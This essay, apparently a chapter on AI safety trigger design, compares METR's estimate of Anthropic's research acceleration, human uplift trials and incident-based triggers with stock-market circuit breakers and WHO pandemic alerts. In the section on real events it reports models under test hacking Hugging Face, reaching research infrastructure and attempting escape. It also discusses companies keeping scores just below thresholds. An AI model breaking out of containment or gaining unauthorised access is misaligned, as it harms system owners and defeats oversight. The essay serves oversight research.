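On 5 November 2026, METR published an outside estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between mid-August and late October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Such access is valuable because most information about AI and its risks has come from the AI companies themselves, as Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

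METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In the main published measurement, scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

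METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If AI explains 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the baseline pace, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the baseline. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

Outsiders can check only part of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to describe the kinds of evidence removed. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have resolved the uncertainty.

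### When Anthropic treated the threshold as met

Anthropic's position changed over about three months. The first two rows come from *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and the others from *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

| 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI makes research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
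| August | Private version of the same report | The best estimate is just below 2, but exceeding 2 is plausible |
| 2 November | Amended prospectus for its share sale | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met it, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

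The last two rows are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's expected progress. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications. Nine days later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had activated part of its policy. The planned response includes logging all critical AI development, using AI to search the logs for threats, ambitious security research and externally reviewed risk reports, but not a pause.

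METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. By METR's calculation, one indicator in the private report implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July. If the models had crossed it, Anthropic's announcement came 118 days later, enough time at double speed for nearly eight months of progress at the old pace.

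### Whether such a trigger can fire in time

A change in pace takes months to show up in the scores. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong thread, puts the recent trend on Anthropic's index at 29 points a year. Dividing that by METR's 1.9 gives a baseline of about 15 points a year. If the pace doubled from that baseline, a model would be only 1.3 points above the old trend after one month, which is less than the gap of 1.6 to 1.7 points between what dprkay takes to be two versions of the same model. After six months the lead would be about 7.6 points and much easier to see, but by then the company would have made a year's worth of progress at the old pace.

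A cut-off of exactly 2 means little, because in the same figures a factor of 1.9 and a factor of 2 differ by about 1.5 points a year on this index.

Anthropic avoided some of the delay by using the word "expect", which allowed it to act on forecasts, but this made the decision harder to check. Zinner notes that the company didn't name the future models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expected from them. A drafter who allows forecasts should require the company to give an outside assessor dated predictions, so that the assessor can later check whether the alarm was justified.

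The cause is also in dispute. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's findings with a rival explanation. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's pace jumped similarly in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic adopted the same training method later.

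dprkay's explanation is a one-time jump with the arrival of Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. On that reading, observed progress had not doubled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that a jump alone might fit the public models but not the unreleased ones that METR included.

METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, since it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. But it claims that AI now explains most of the acceleration. According to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that claim, so readers have no good way to choose between the two accounts.

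The cause of faster progress hardly matters for a review, because any speed-up leaves less time to prepare. It matters more for predicting whether progress will keep accelerating, and the evidence on that is mixed. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the recent speed-up rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would hold back research, but that a shortage could still do so later.

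Anthropic suggests in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder responses might be sensible. One such rule would start an outside review when measured progress reached 1.5 times a fixed baseline, whatever the cause. Only the more burdensome response would depend on showing that AI was the cause. The rule would also have to fix the index, baseline period and method of analysis in advance. Otherwise, with results ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, a company could pick a defensible method that kept it below the threshold.

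### Trials that compare people with and without a model

Research speed is weak evidence of whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, and a controlled trial tests this more directly. In the trials that Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes, novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures how much the model helps, which is often called uplift.

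The Forum places such trials last in a series of tests. A developer first compares the new model with older ones on ordinary benchmarks. If that isn't enough to clear the model, the developer tests whether the model can remove a particular obstacle, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. When no obstacle clearly remains, the developer simulates the whole process. This requires no assumption about which step is hardest, but it takes more people and time.

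To make the comparison fair, organisers should assign people to the two groups at random and give both the same tasks, time and ordinary reference material. The tasks should use harmless substitutes for the dangerous materials. The model shouldn't refuse to help, or the trial will measure its safeguards as well as its ability.

The number of participants depends on how large an effect the organisers want to detect. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is

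n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The factor 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 10% of novices succeed without the model and 30% with it, the trial needs about 59 people per group. If the model raises success only to 15%, the trial needs about 680 per group.

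If each person works 80 hours at $50 an hour, pay would come to about $470,000 for the smaller trial and almost $5.5 million for the larger one, before laboratory costs. A cheaper trial may be inconclusive. With 20 people per group and success rates of 10% without the model and 25% with it, the 95% confidence interval runs from an 8-point decrease in success to a 38-point increase. Anthropic's biology trial was inconclusive even though it was well funded.

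If a trial shows that a model clearly helps novices, a stronger successor with the same access to tools probably will too. But a finding of no help applies only to the model tested and weaker ones, so a company that releases a new model every few months may never have an up-to-date negative result.

The comparison group also goes out of date. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without AI, 25% with last year's model and 30% with the new one. The new model adds 20 percentage points over no AI but only 5 over last year's model, and detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,250 people per group. Several increases that are each too small to detect could add up to a large one.

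Keeping a comparison group without AI holds the baseline constant, but the comparison becomes artificial once people use AI for everything. Suitable participants also become harder to find. Researchers who timed software developers in early 2025 found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. By early 2026, they thought AI probably helped developers more than before, but their new trial provided very weak evidence of how much. Lower pay had affected who took part, and the researchers couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

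A third group that uses an older reference model would show whether the danger was growing. A drafter should still base the threshold on the comparison with no AI, which would measure the total danger, because otherwise the trigger would become harder to meet each time companies released a better model.

### Real events as triggers

Real events leave less room than test scores for argument about whether a model can do something. OpenAI's Astra, for example, showed its skill directly when it took control of a widely used browser. A trigger could fire when a model finds a serious, previously unknown software flaw, gets out of its test environment, or helps someone carry out an attack.

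The OpenAI incidents of July 2026, in which models under test hacked Hugging Face and other services, show the advantages and limits of such a rule. One breach, on 19 July, reached OpenAI's own research infrastructure during an evaluation called ExploitGym. The incidents are hard to dispute because they were real intrusions into identifiable systems. A trigger worded as "a model gains access to a system without permission" would clearly have fired.

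The trigger would also have fired only after the damage was done. Outsiders could learn of the events only when someone disclosed them. In November, nearly four months after the breach of 19 July, dprkay was still drawing readers' attention to a brief OpenAI report about it. Public reports of previously unknown software flaws are similarly delayed, because researchers often keep the flaws secret until the software's maker has fixed them.

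The July incidents also reflected poor containment, since the safeguards OpenAI used for customers were apparently not fully in force. A rule that ranked models by attempted break-ins would also have put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of the more capable Astra, which never tried to break out in OpenAI's later simulation. The sensible first response to an escape is therefore to secure the test environment. The company can then repeat the task in a sealed copy to learn what the model can do and how often it tries.

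Counts of events are even harder to interpret than single events, because they grow with use. If a model tries to escape in one run out of 10,000, a company that runs it a million times can expect about 100 attempts, while one that runs it 50,000 times can expect five. Companies with better monitoring also find more misuse, so a trigger based on the number of misuse reports would penalise those that look hardest. It is better to let one confirmed severe event set off the review, whoever discovers it, and to back the rule with a legal duty to report.

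A period without incidents is poor evidence of safety, since a model may have an ability that nobody has used yet. Also, a dramatic incident may not be the most important warning. Cotra considers METR's findings on research speed much more important evidence about AI risk than the attack on Hugging Face.

### How the three compare

| | Research speed | Trials with people | Real events |
|---|---|---|---|
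| Delay | Several months, or less if the company acts on forecasts | Often months, and the model may already be public | The harm may come first, and disclosure can take months more |
| Cost | About half a person-year of work for METR, plus access to confidential data | About $470,000 to $5.5 million in pay in the examples above | Little until an event happens, then the cost of investigating it |
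| Ways to game it | Choosing a fast baseline, a convenient index or a cautious forecast | Choosing unsuitable participants, short deadlines or a model that refuses | Hiding events or not looking for them |
| Typical false alarm | Progress sped up for another reason, or the scores were noisy | A chance difference, or success that wouldn't carry over to a real attack | Weak containment let a model do something that needed little skill |

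A confirmed event should start a review at once, since waiting for better evidence would only add to the delay. Research speed is better checked regularly, perhaps every quarter, with preparation starting when the pace picks up. Trials are too slow to give the first warning, but they can help decide whether to keep expensive safeguards against weapons in place. A trial or a real event can also confirm a high benchmark score before a company orders a pause. Leaked questions and faulty answer keys don't affect either one, so both provide stronger confirmation than a second benchmark would.

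## Fixed or moving thresholds: the record of stock-market circuit breakers

Since 1988, stock exchanges have used a real event, a fall in share prices, as a trigger. When prices fall by a set amount, a market-wide circuit breaker stops trading for a set time. US exchanges have changed their thresholds three times because levels that had suited the market became unsuitable within a few years.

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes the current rules. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' regulator, wrote it at the government's request. Every second, a computer system compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, with its previous close. A fall of 7% before 3:25 p.m. stops all share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it again, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

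Circuit breakers are meant to replace improvised trading halts with a planned one that applies everywhere, not to prevent falls. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost 22.6%. The next day sellers so outnumbered buyers that exchanges stopped trading in one share or option after another, without coordination, and the whole market nearly shut down. Circuit breakers use the fall in an index as a measure of whether the market is running out of buyers.

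### How 250 points went stale

The first US rule, from October 1988, stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400. These were falls of 12% and 19% at the time. As the Dow rose, 250 points became a smaller share of it. The index levels in the table are approximate, calculated from the percentages that regulators, exchanges and the press gave.

| Date | Dow, roughly | First threshold, in points | Fall needed |
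|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 2,080 | 250 | 12% |
| July 1996 | 5,560 | 250 | 4.5% |
| Late 1996 | 6,100 | 250 | 4.1% |
| Exchanges' proposal for January 1997 | 6,480 | 350 | 5.4% |
| 27 October 1997 | 7,715 | 350 | 4.5% |

The government working group that recommended the first thresholds expected quarterly reviews to keep them near 12% and 20%, according to *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), a staff report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Instead, the exchanges renewed the rule each year with the same numbers. By late 1996 the SEC was urging them to allow halts only in declines of "historic proportions", the Los Angeles Times reported in *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*. In January 1997 the exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, which were still fixed numbers and represented much smaller percentage declines than the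 original thresholds had.

The Dow first triggered both thresholds nine months later, on 27 October 1997. It was down 350 points at 2:36 p.m., which stopped trading until 3:06. By 3:30 it was down 550 points, which closed the market 30 minutes early. The next day the index rose 4.7%. If the first threshold had still been 12% of the index, it would have been about 926 points, and the day's loss of 554 points would not have stopped trading.

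The SEC staff had evidence beyond the index for treating these halts as false alarms. They interviewed traders at the twelve most active brokers and the three most active fund groups, and examined how easily investors could trade shares. All the firms thought the first threshold was too low, and the staff found that the market was still working. Falls of that size had occurred on 11 earlier days since 1945.

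The second false alarm did more harm than the first. Most firms waited out the first halt, but the early close left one firm unable to exit an options position, and it lost more than $1 million. The staff thought such losses could have been many times larger on a day when more options expired.

The Dow took nine years to rise 3.7-fold. At the tenfold yearly growth described earlier, AI time horizons rise that much in less than seven months. A threshold written in hours of task length can therefore become outdated much faster than the 250-point threshold did. The fixed counts of training computation in AI laws have a similar weakness.

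### Percentages, and the miss of May 2010

In January 1998, the SEC testified that the proposed thresholds of 10% and 20% would have triggered trading halts in only two market events since 1915, the crashes of 1929 and 1987. That April the exchanges adopted new thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%. At the start of each quarter they converted the percentages into points, using the Dow's average close in the previous month.

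Quarterly recalculation limited how far a threshold could drift from its intended percentage. If the Dow's average was 8,000, the first threshold was 800 points for the quarter. If the Dow then rose to 8,800, an 800-point fall was 9.1%, and the next recalculation restored the 10%.

The new rule did not halt trading during the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. the Dow fell about 9%, short of the 10% threshold, then recovered within minutes. *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020), by the US exchange IEX, reports a consensus that a halt would have been better.

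A lower threshold alone would not have helped, because the rules allowed no first-level halt after 2:30 p.m. The exchanges fixed both faults in rules that regulators approved in 2012. They lowered the thresholds to 7%, 13% and 20%, recalculated them daily, and extended the hours for the first two levels to 3:25 p.m. They also replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500.

The index had also hidden the worst falls. About 14% of securities fell further than the overall market, and some traded at one cent. Regulators therefore added circuit breakers for single stocks, and later Limit Up-Limit Down, which pauses trading in a security when its price moves outside a set band. On 24 August 2015 it paused trading 1,278 times, by a commonly cited count, while the S&P 500 never fell as much as 6% and no market-wide halt occurred. Frequent pauses are tolerable when each affects only one security. AI rule-makers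 could likewise set separate triggers with mild responses for individual fields, because a composite index can hide a large change in one of them.

### The four halts of March 2020

The first-level halt stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. Three came within six minutes of the market's opening. On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the opening, before most of its stocks had completed their opening auctions on their main exchanges.

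The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and apparently calmed the market without causing harm. Exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities on time, all S&P 500 stocks reopened within 15 minutes after each halt ended, and price swings soon subsided. But the group consisted of the exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so the people who ran the mechanism were evaluating their own work. Prices might also have settled without the halts.

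*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a stronger method, comparing changes after the halts with changes in a comparison group. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after reopening, but so did trading volume, and investors bought more of the hardest-hit stocks. The study found that, on balance, the halts helped to stabilise the market. This supports the exchanges' conclusion, though only for a single crisis.

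The economist Hui Chen, in an account from MIT Sloan, asked whether so many halts were necessary during a major shock to the economy itself. Prices were falling in response to real economic news, which a halt couldn't change.

The halts also exposed a gap in coordination between markets. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where futures on the index trade, halted trading manually after a conference call. Its halts came about a minute late, and about 4,400 contracts traded in between. The gap is much larger when one AI company pauses and its competitors continue.

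### Rushing to trade before the halt

A circuit breaker can make prices more likely to reach the threshold that triggers it. Investors who expect a halt may sell early because they fear being unable to sell later, and their sales push the price closer to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) compare a model market with and without a circuit breaker. With one, volatility rises sharply and trading surges as prices approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely (the "magnet effect"). An earlier version by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) found that the breaker also tends to lower the share price. The 2024 paper reports market data that support the model. It also finds that a circuit breaker can affect investors' overall welfare, and Chen and colleagues don't treat the magnet effect as a reason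 to abolish halts.

Higher volatility is enough to produce the effect, even if prices have no tendency to fall. For a price that moves at random without a trend, the chance of touching a threshold before the close is

P = 2 × Φ(−d / s).

Here d is the distance to the threshold, s is the standard deviation of the price's movement over the rest of the day, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If d and s are both 1 percentage point, the chance is 32%. If nervous trading doubles s to 2 points, the chance rises to 62%.

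The evidence from real markets is mixed. On 27 October 1997 the Dow came within seven points of the first threshold at 1:59 p.m. and then recovered about 70 points, which doesn't look like a magnet effect. The evidence for one is stronger at the second threshold. Prices fell ten times as fast in the 24 minutes before it was reached as they had in the morning, and nearly all the firms that the SEC staff interviewed described a strong pull toward it. The staff couldn't tell whether this was caused by the threshold itself or by the knowledge that crossing it would end the trading day.

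The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13% in March 2020. It noted that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. The WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, also found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. But March 2020 is weak evidence for or against a magnet effect, because only the halt of 18 March followed a gradual fall during the day. The other three came so soon after the opening that traders had little time to react to an approaching threshold.

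### China's two levels, and why spacing matters

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of January 2016. A fall of 5% stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the market crossed both thresholds and closed early. It did so again on 7 January, and regulators then suspended the rule.

*Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment. It also reports a magnet effect, in which the market is pulled towards the thresholds as it nears them. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied the pull of the upper limit on a single stock's price. On one measure, this pull grew sixfold as the index came within 3% of the market-wide threshold, but the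 result is based on a small group of stocks.

The thresholds were also too close together. If a market reopens at the first threshold and s is 3 percentage points, the formula gives the chance of reaching the second threshold without any magnet effect.

| Rule | First two thresholds | Gap, in points | Chance of reaching the second | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2016 | 5% and 7% | 2 | 50% | The second fired on both days |
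| US, October 1997 | 4.5% and 7.1% | 2.6 | 39% | The second fired 24 minutes after trading resumed |
| US, March 2020 | 7% and 13% | 6 | 5% | The second never fired |

The real markets differed in volatility, so the percentages are only illustrative. But the small gaps between thresholds left little room for the first response to work before the second took effect.

An AI policy with two levels also needs room between them. In the earlier example, a company tested every 90 days and needed 60 days to work on safeguards, so time horizons could grow 2.2-fold before it was ready. If reaching the first level starts that work, the second level should be at least 2.2 times as high. It should be higher still if a single new model could jump past both levels, much as prices jumped past the first threshold almost at the opening on 16 March 2020.

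### Percentages go stale too

South Korea's experience in 2026 shows that a threshold set as a percentage can still be crossed unusually often. The Korea Exchange has a mild trigger called a sidecar, which suspends automated trading of groups of stocks for five minutes. Under a rule dating from 2001, it fires on the main market when futures on the Kospi 200 index rise or fall 5% and stay there for a minute. *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) counts 49 sidecars on the main market by 23 September, compared with 26 in all of 2008.

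A 5% threshold automatically grows in points as the index rises, but it does not adjust when prices start to swing more widely. If daily movements followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1%, a move of at least 5% in either direction would be extremely rare. With a standard deviation of 3%, it would happen on about one day in ten. Real prices have more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts, but 5% moves still become more common as volatility rises.

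The sidecar, the milder response, often failed to stop a fall. On 28 July the main index opened 5.26% lower and set off a sidecar, and its loss later passed 8%, which stopped all trading for 20 minutes, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The same sequence followed the next day. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that by 6 November the exchange had activated its full circuit breaker ten times that year.

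In *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026), critics say that investors may rush to trade as a sidecar approaches and that orders pile up during the suspension. An economist replies that the market had overheated and had to fall anyway. Both could be right, because a sidecar can correctly detect a volatile market and still not help. The US scrapped its sidecars in 1999. Hong Kong's milder response for large stocks lets trading continue within a limited price range for five minutes.

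A regulator could set the threshold at a multiple of recent volatility. The circuit breaker would then trip less often in turbulent years, but the threshold would also rise during a crisis, when buyers might be about to disappear. The regulator would first have to decide whether a 5% fall had become less dangerous or only more common.

US exchanges are extending their trading hours, while the market-wide circuit-breaker thresholds apply from 9:30 a.m. Bureaucracy Times' *Wall Street Prepares for 23-Hour Trading* (2026) reports that the exchange NYSE Arca will start 23-hour trading on 6 December 2026, with temporary volatility protections and revised halt rules. The New York Stock Exchange plans 20% price limits for its overnight session, according to EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026). Clancy's *Doubts linger over start date for 24-hour US stock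 trading* (2026) reported that questions about circuit breakers remained open in May. Daily recalculation keeps a percentage threshold current, but someone still has to notice when activity moves to hours or products that the rule doesn't cover.

### Which AI thresholds should move

The Dow threshold needed to move because a 250-point loss was a much smaller share of investors' wealth in 1997 than in 1988, and so mattered less to them. Some AI events are also defined relative to a changing baseline, such as the new state of the art that Magic's fixed 50% threshold was meant to mark.

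A model's ability to help a novice make a weapon is different, because the danger doesn't shrink when other models improve. Suppose a rule requires a review only if a new model scores at least 10 points above the best existing one. Five successive models could each gain 6 points, for a total of 30, without triggering a review. For this kind of capability, the threshold should stay a fixed distance above a named older model, even when testers replace a saturated test.

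Thresholds that need to change should be updated on a schedule. The quarterly reviews hoped for in 1988 did not lead to updated thresholds, but the 1998 rule included a formula and a date, so the exchanges no longer had to agree on a new number each time. An AI rule could require testers to recalculate a relative threshold every quarter from a specified set of models. This is harder than looking up yesterday's closing price, because someone has to run the tests and decide which models belong in the set.

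AI companies near a threshold will probably behave differently from traders under the magnet effect. Traders rush to act before a halt and may push prices across the threshold, while an AI company has a reason to keep its measured score just below the threshold. The company might also hurry to release a model before a planned test. Regulators can check whether scores cluster just below the threshold. If 12 results lie close to a threshold and each is equally likely to fall on either side, 11 or more will fall below it only about once in 300 cases. Such a pattern would justify checking how hard the companies tried to bring out their models' abilities, though it wouldn't prove manipulation.

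### Where the comparison fails

Share prices are public, so an exchange can't understate a fall, but AI companies usually test their own unreleased models. The S&P 500 also updates every second, while months may pass between full tests of a model. Outside assessors and a buffer below the feared capability level therefore matter much more for an AI trigger than for a circuit breaker.

The larger difference is that prices can recover quickly, while an AI model generally keeps an ability once it has it. The Dow regained most of its loss within minutes in May 2010. A first-level halt today lasts 15 minutes, even if it was unnecessary, and the breaker resets the next morning. A mistaken AI pause can last for weeks, so AI regulators have less room to learn from false alarms than stock exchanges do.

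Exchanges also had a much better record to work from than people drafting AI rules do. They had daily prices going back to 1915 and still moved the first US threshold from 12% to 5.4%, then to 10% and then to 7%. People drafting AI rules have only a few years of scores from tests that keep changing, so they should expect to get their first number wrong.

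## One alarm or several levels: the record of pandemic alerts

A stock exchange knows what to measure and mainly has to choose how far prices may fall before it acts. Public-health agencies have also had to choose what to measure, how many alarm levels to use and when to end an alarm.

The World Health Organization (WHO) formerly used a six-phase scale for influenza. It also has a single formal alarm for dangerous events of any kind, called the public health emergency of international concern.

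### How phase 6 fired in 2009

The six phases were based on how far a new influenza virus had spread among people. At phase 4 the virus was spreading steadily in a community, at phase 5 in at least two countries in one WHO region, and at phase 6 in a country in another region as well. The phases did not depend on how ill people became.

A new H1N1 virus appeared in North America in April 2009. WHO declared an international emergency on 25 April and raised its pandemic alert to phase 5 four days later. In May several governments, including Britain's, urged WHO to consider severity before raising the alert again, and it waited for some weeks. It declared phase 6 on 11 June, when there were nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries. The same day its Director-General, Margaret Chan, said that most patients had mild symptoms and recovered fully.

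Many governments had tied their national plans to the phases, and some had vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6. They had planned for a much deadlier virus. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and used roughly 6 million.

Critics in the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO of wasting public money and of secrecy. Journalists reported in the medical journal BMJ that drug companies had paid some of the experts who helped draft WHO's pandemic guidance. WHO also kept the names of its emergency advisers secret during the pandemic. In May 2009 it removed from its website a description of pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", so it appeared to have lowered its threshold for declaring a pandemic.

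An outside committee under Harvey Fineberg, a US physician, reviewed the episode. Its report, *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (WHO, 2011), found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decisions. But it criticised WHO for lacking a consistent measure of severity and for using needlessly complicated phases. It also concluded that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic.

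Declaring phase 6 was correct under its definition, because the virus had spread across the world. Researchers later estimated that it killed between 151,700 and 575,400 people in its first year. That total was similar to an ordinary influenza season's, though the victims were younger, most of them under 65. The problem was that the definition left out severity and contracts treated every phase 6 alike.

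In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four broader ones and separated them from national action, so that countries would act on their own risk assessments. This prevents a global label from setting off an unsuitable national response, but it also lets a slow government wait. WHO later began to assess separately how easily an influenza virus spreads, how ill it makes people and how much it strains society.

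### The four notification questions

The single alarm depends on countries reporting events to WHO. Under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement with 197 parties, a country must report a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. Annex 2 of the regulations contains four questions for deciding what to report. CDC's *International Health Regulations*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, explains them. In short, they ask:

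- Does the event do serious harm to public health?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is it likely enough to reach other countries to cause concern?
- Could it well lead governments to restrict travel or trade?

An event must be reported if at least two of the answers are yes. WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events* also requires a report for a few diseases whatever the answers, including polio from the wild virus and human influenza of a new subtype.

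*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the questions on 175 past events. An investigator answered them using only what people knew at the time. Three experts, who didn't see those answers, then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern.

The questions flagged 44 of the 46 events the experts picked out, but also 80 of the other 129, so only about one alarm in three was real. Reporting every event would have caught the two missed ones and added 49 false alarms. Asking the questions was worthwhile only if a miss did less than about 25 times the harm of a false alarm. With the losses used earlier for AI reviews, 50 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, reporting everything would have led to a smaller total loss. Two misses are too few for a precise ratio, but Edelstein and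 colleagues also think false alarms are better than misses as long as countries report few events.

The questions differed greatly in reliability. The investigator's answers matched the experts' for 96% of events on travel and trade restrictions and 81% on international spread, but only 58% on whether an event was unusual. They matched for 50% on seriousness, no better than chance, so severity, which WHO's phases had left out, was the hardest to judge.

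Countries also disagree about which events to report. An earlier study gave ten invented events to the national offices that report to WHO. When most offices thought an event was reportable, typically about four in five agreed. They split almost evenly on the other events. Edelstein and colleagues suggest training and more specific definitions of "serious" and "unusual", although they accept that loose wording helps the questions cover threats nobody has foreseen.

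### How long the declarations took

Once WHO knows of an event, its Director-General decides whether to declare an emergency, normally after hearing from a committee of experts. The case counts in the table are approximate.

| Outbreak | WHO received first report | Declaration | Delay | Reported cases at declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 days | 1,700 |
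| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days | 7,800 |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 days | 16,000 |

An independent panel called the delay in declaring Ebola an emergency unjustifiable. WHO officials had worried that a declaration would antagonise the affected countries and harm their economies. A declaration is meant to bring help, but other governments often respond with travel bans, which gives a country a reason to play down an outbreak.

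The COVID-19 committee was split on 22 and 23 January 2020, and it asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. WHO declared the emergency a week later, but many governments did little until 11 March, when WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, a term with no legal force under the regulations at the time. An earlier declaration would have gained a week, less than the month or more that governments lost by responding slowly.

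For mpox, committee members leaned nine to six against declaring an emergency, but Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one. In May 2026, he declared another over Bundibugyo virus, a rare type of Ebola, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Anderson (2026), in *WHO*, a news report from Geneva, writes that this was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency before convening the committee.

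WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) sets out the Director-General's reasons under each part of the legal definition. Congo had reported only eight confirmed cases, along with 246 suspected ones. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak, and Uganda had found two apparently unlinked cases. WHO corrected the statement the same day because a supposed case in Kinshasa had tested negative, but it kept the decision, which had not depended on that case.

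The declaration came within two days of the first Ugandan case, but WHO staff thought the outbreak had probably begun a couple of months earlier. Anderson reports that war and poor roads slowed detection and samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to the only laboratory in the country that could identify the virus. The usual test was designed for the more common Zaire type of Ebola and missed Bundibugyo in those samples. A fast decision can't make up for a test designed for the wrong target, and an AI evaluation built around familiar attack methods could fail in the same way.

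### The "pandemic emergency" tier

Since 19 September 2025 WHO has had a level above the international emergency. World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024) defines a "pandemic emergency" as an international emergency, caused by a communicable disease, that meets four conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several countries.
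- It exceeds what their health systems can handle.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption.
- It requires rapid international action involving whole governments and societies.

A high risk is enough to meet each of the first three conditions, so WHO can act on a forecast. Governments rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" below the international emergency. WHO now has a new level at the top of the scale, but it still has no formal level for early uncertainty of the kind that divided the COVID-19 committee.

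The Ebola epidemic was the first prominent test of the new, higher level. WHO decided in May and again in August that the epidemic didn't qualify, according to its *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases by 17 November and that 48.9% of those patients had died. A week later the count had passed 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). WHO again renewed the international emergency. As of early December 2026, it appears not to have used the higher level for any disease.

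The new definition corrects the fault of phase 6, because wide spread alone no longer triggers the top level. But all four conditions must hold, so a disease that kills half its confirmed patients can remain below the top level if it stays mostly in one country. That is acceptable only because the lower alarm already covers such a disease, whereas a single-level rule with the same four conditions would have raised no alarm.

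### When the CDC changed its measure

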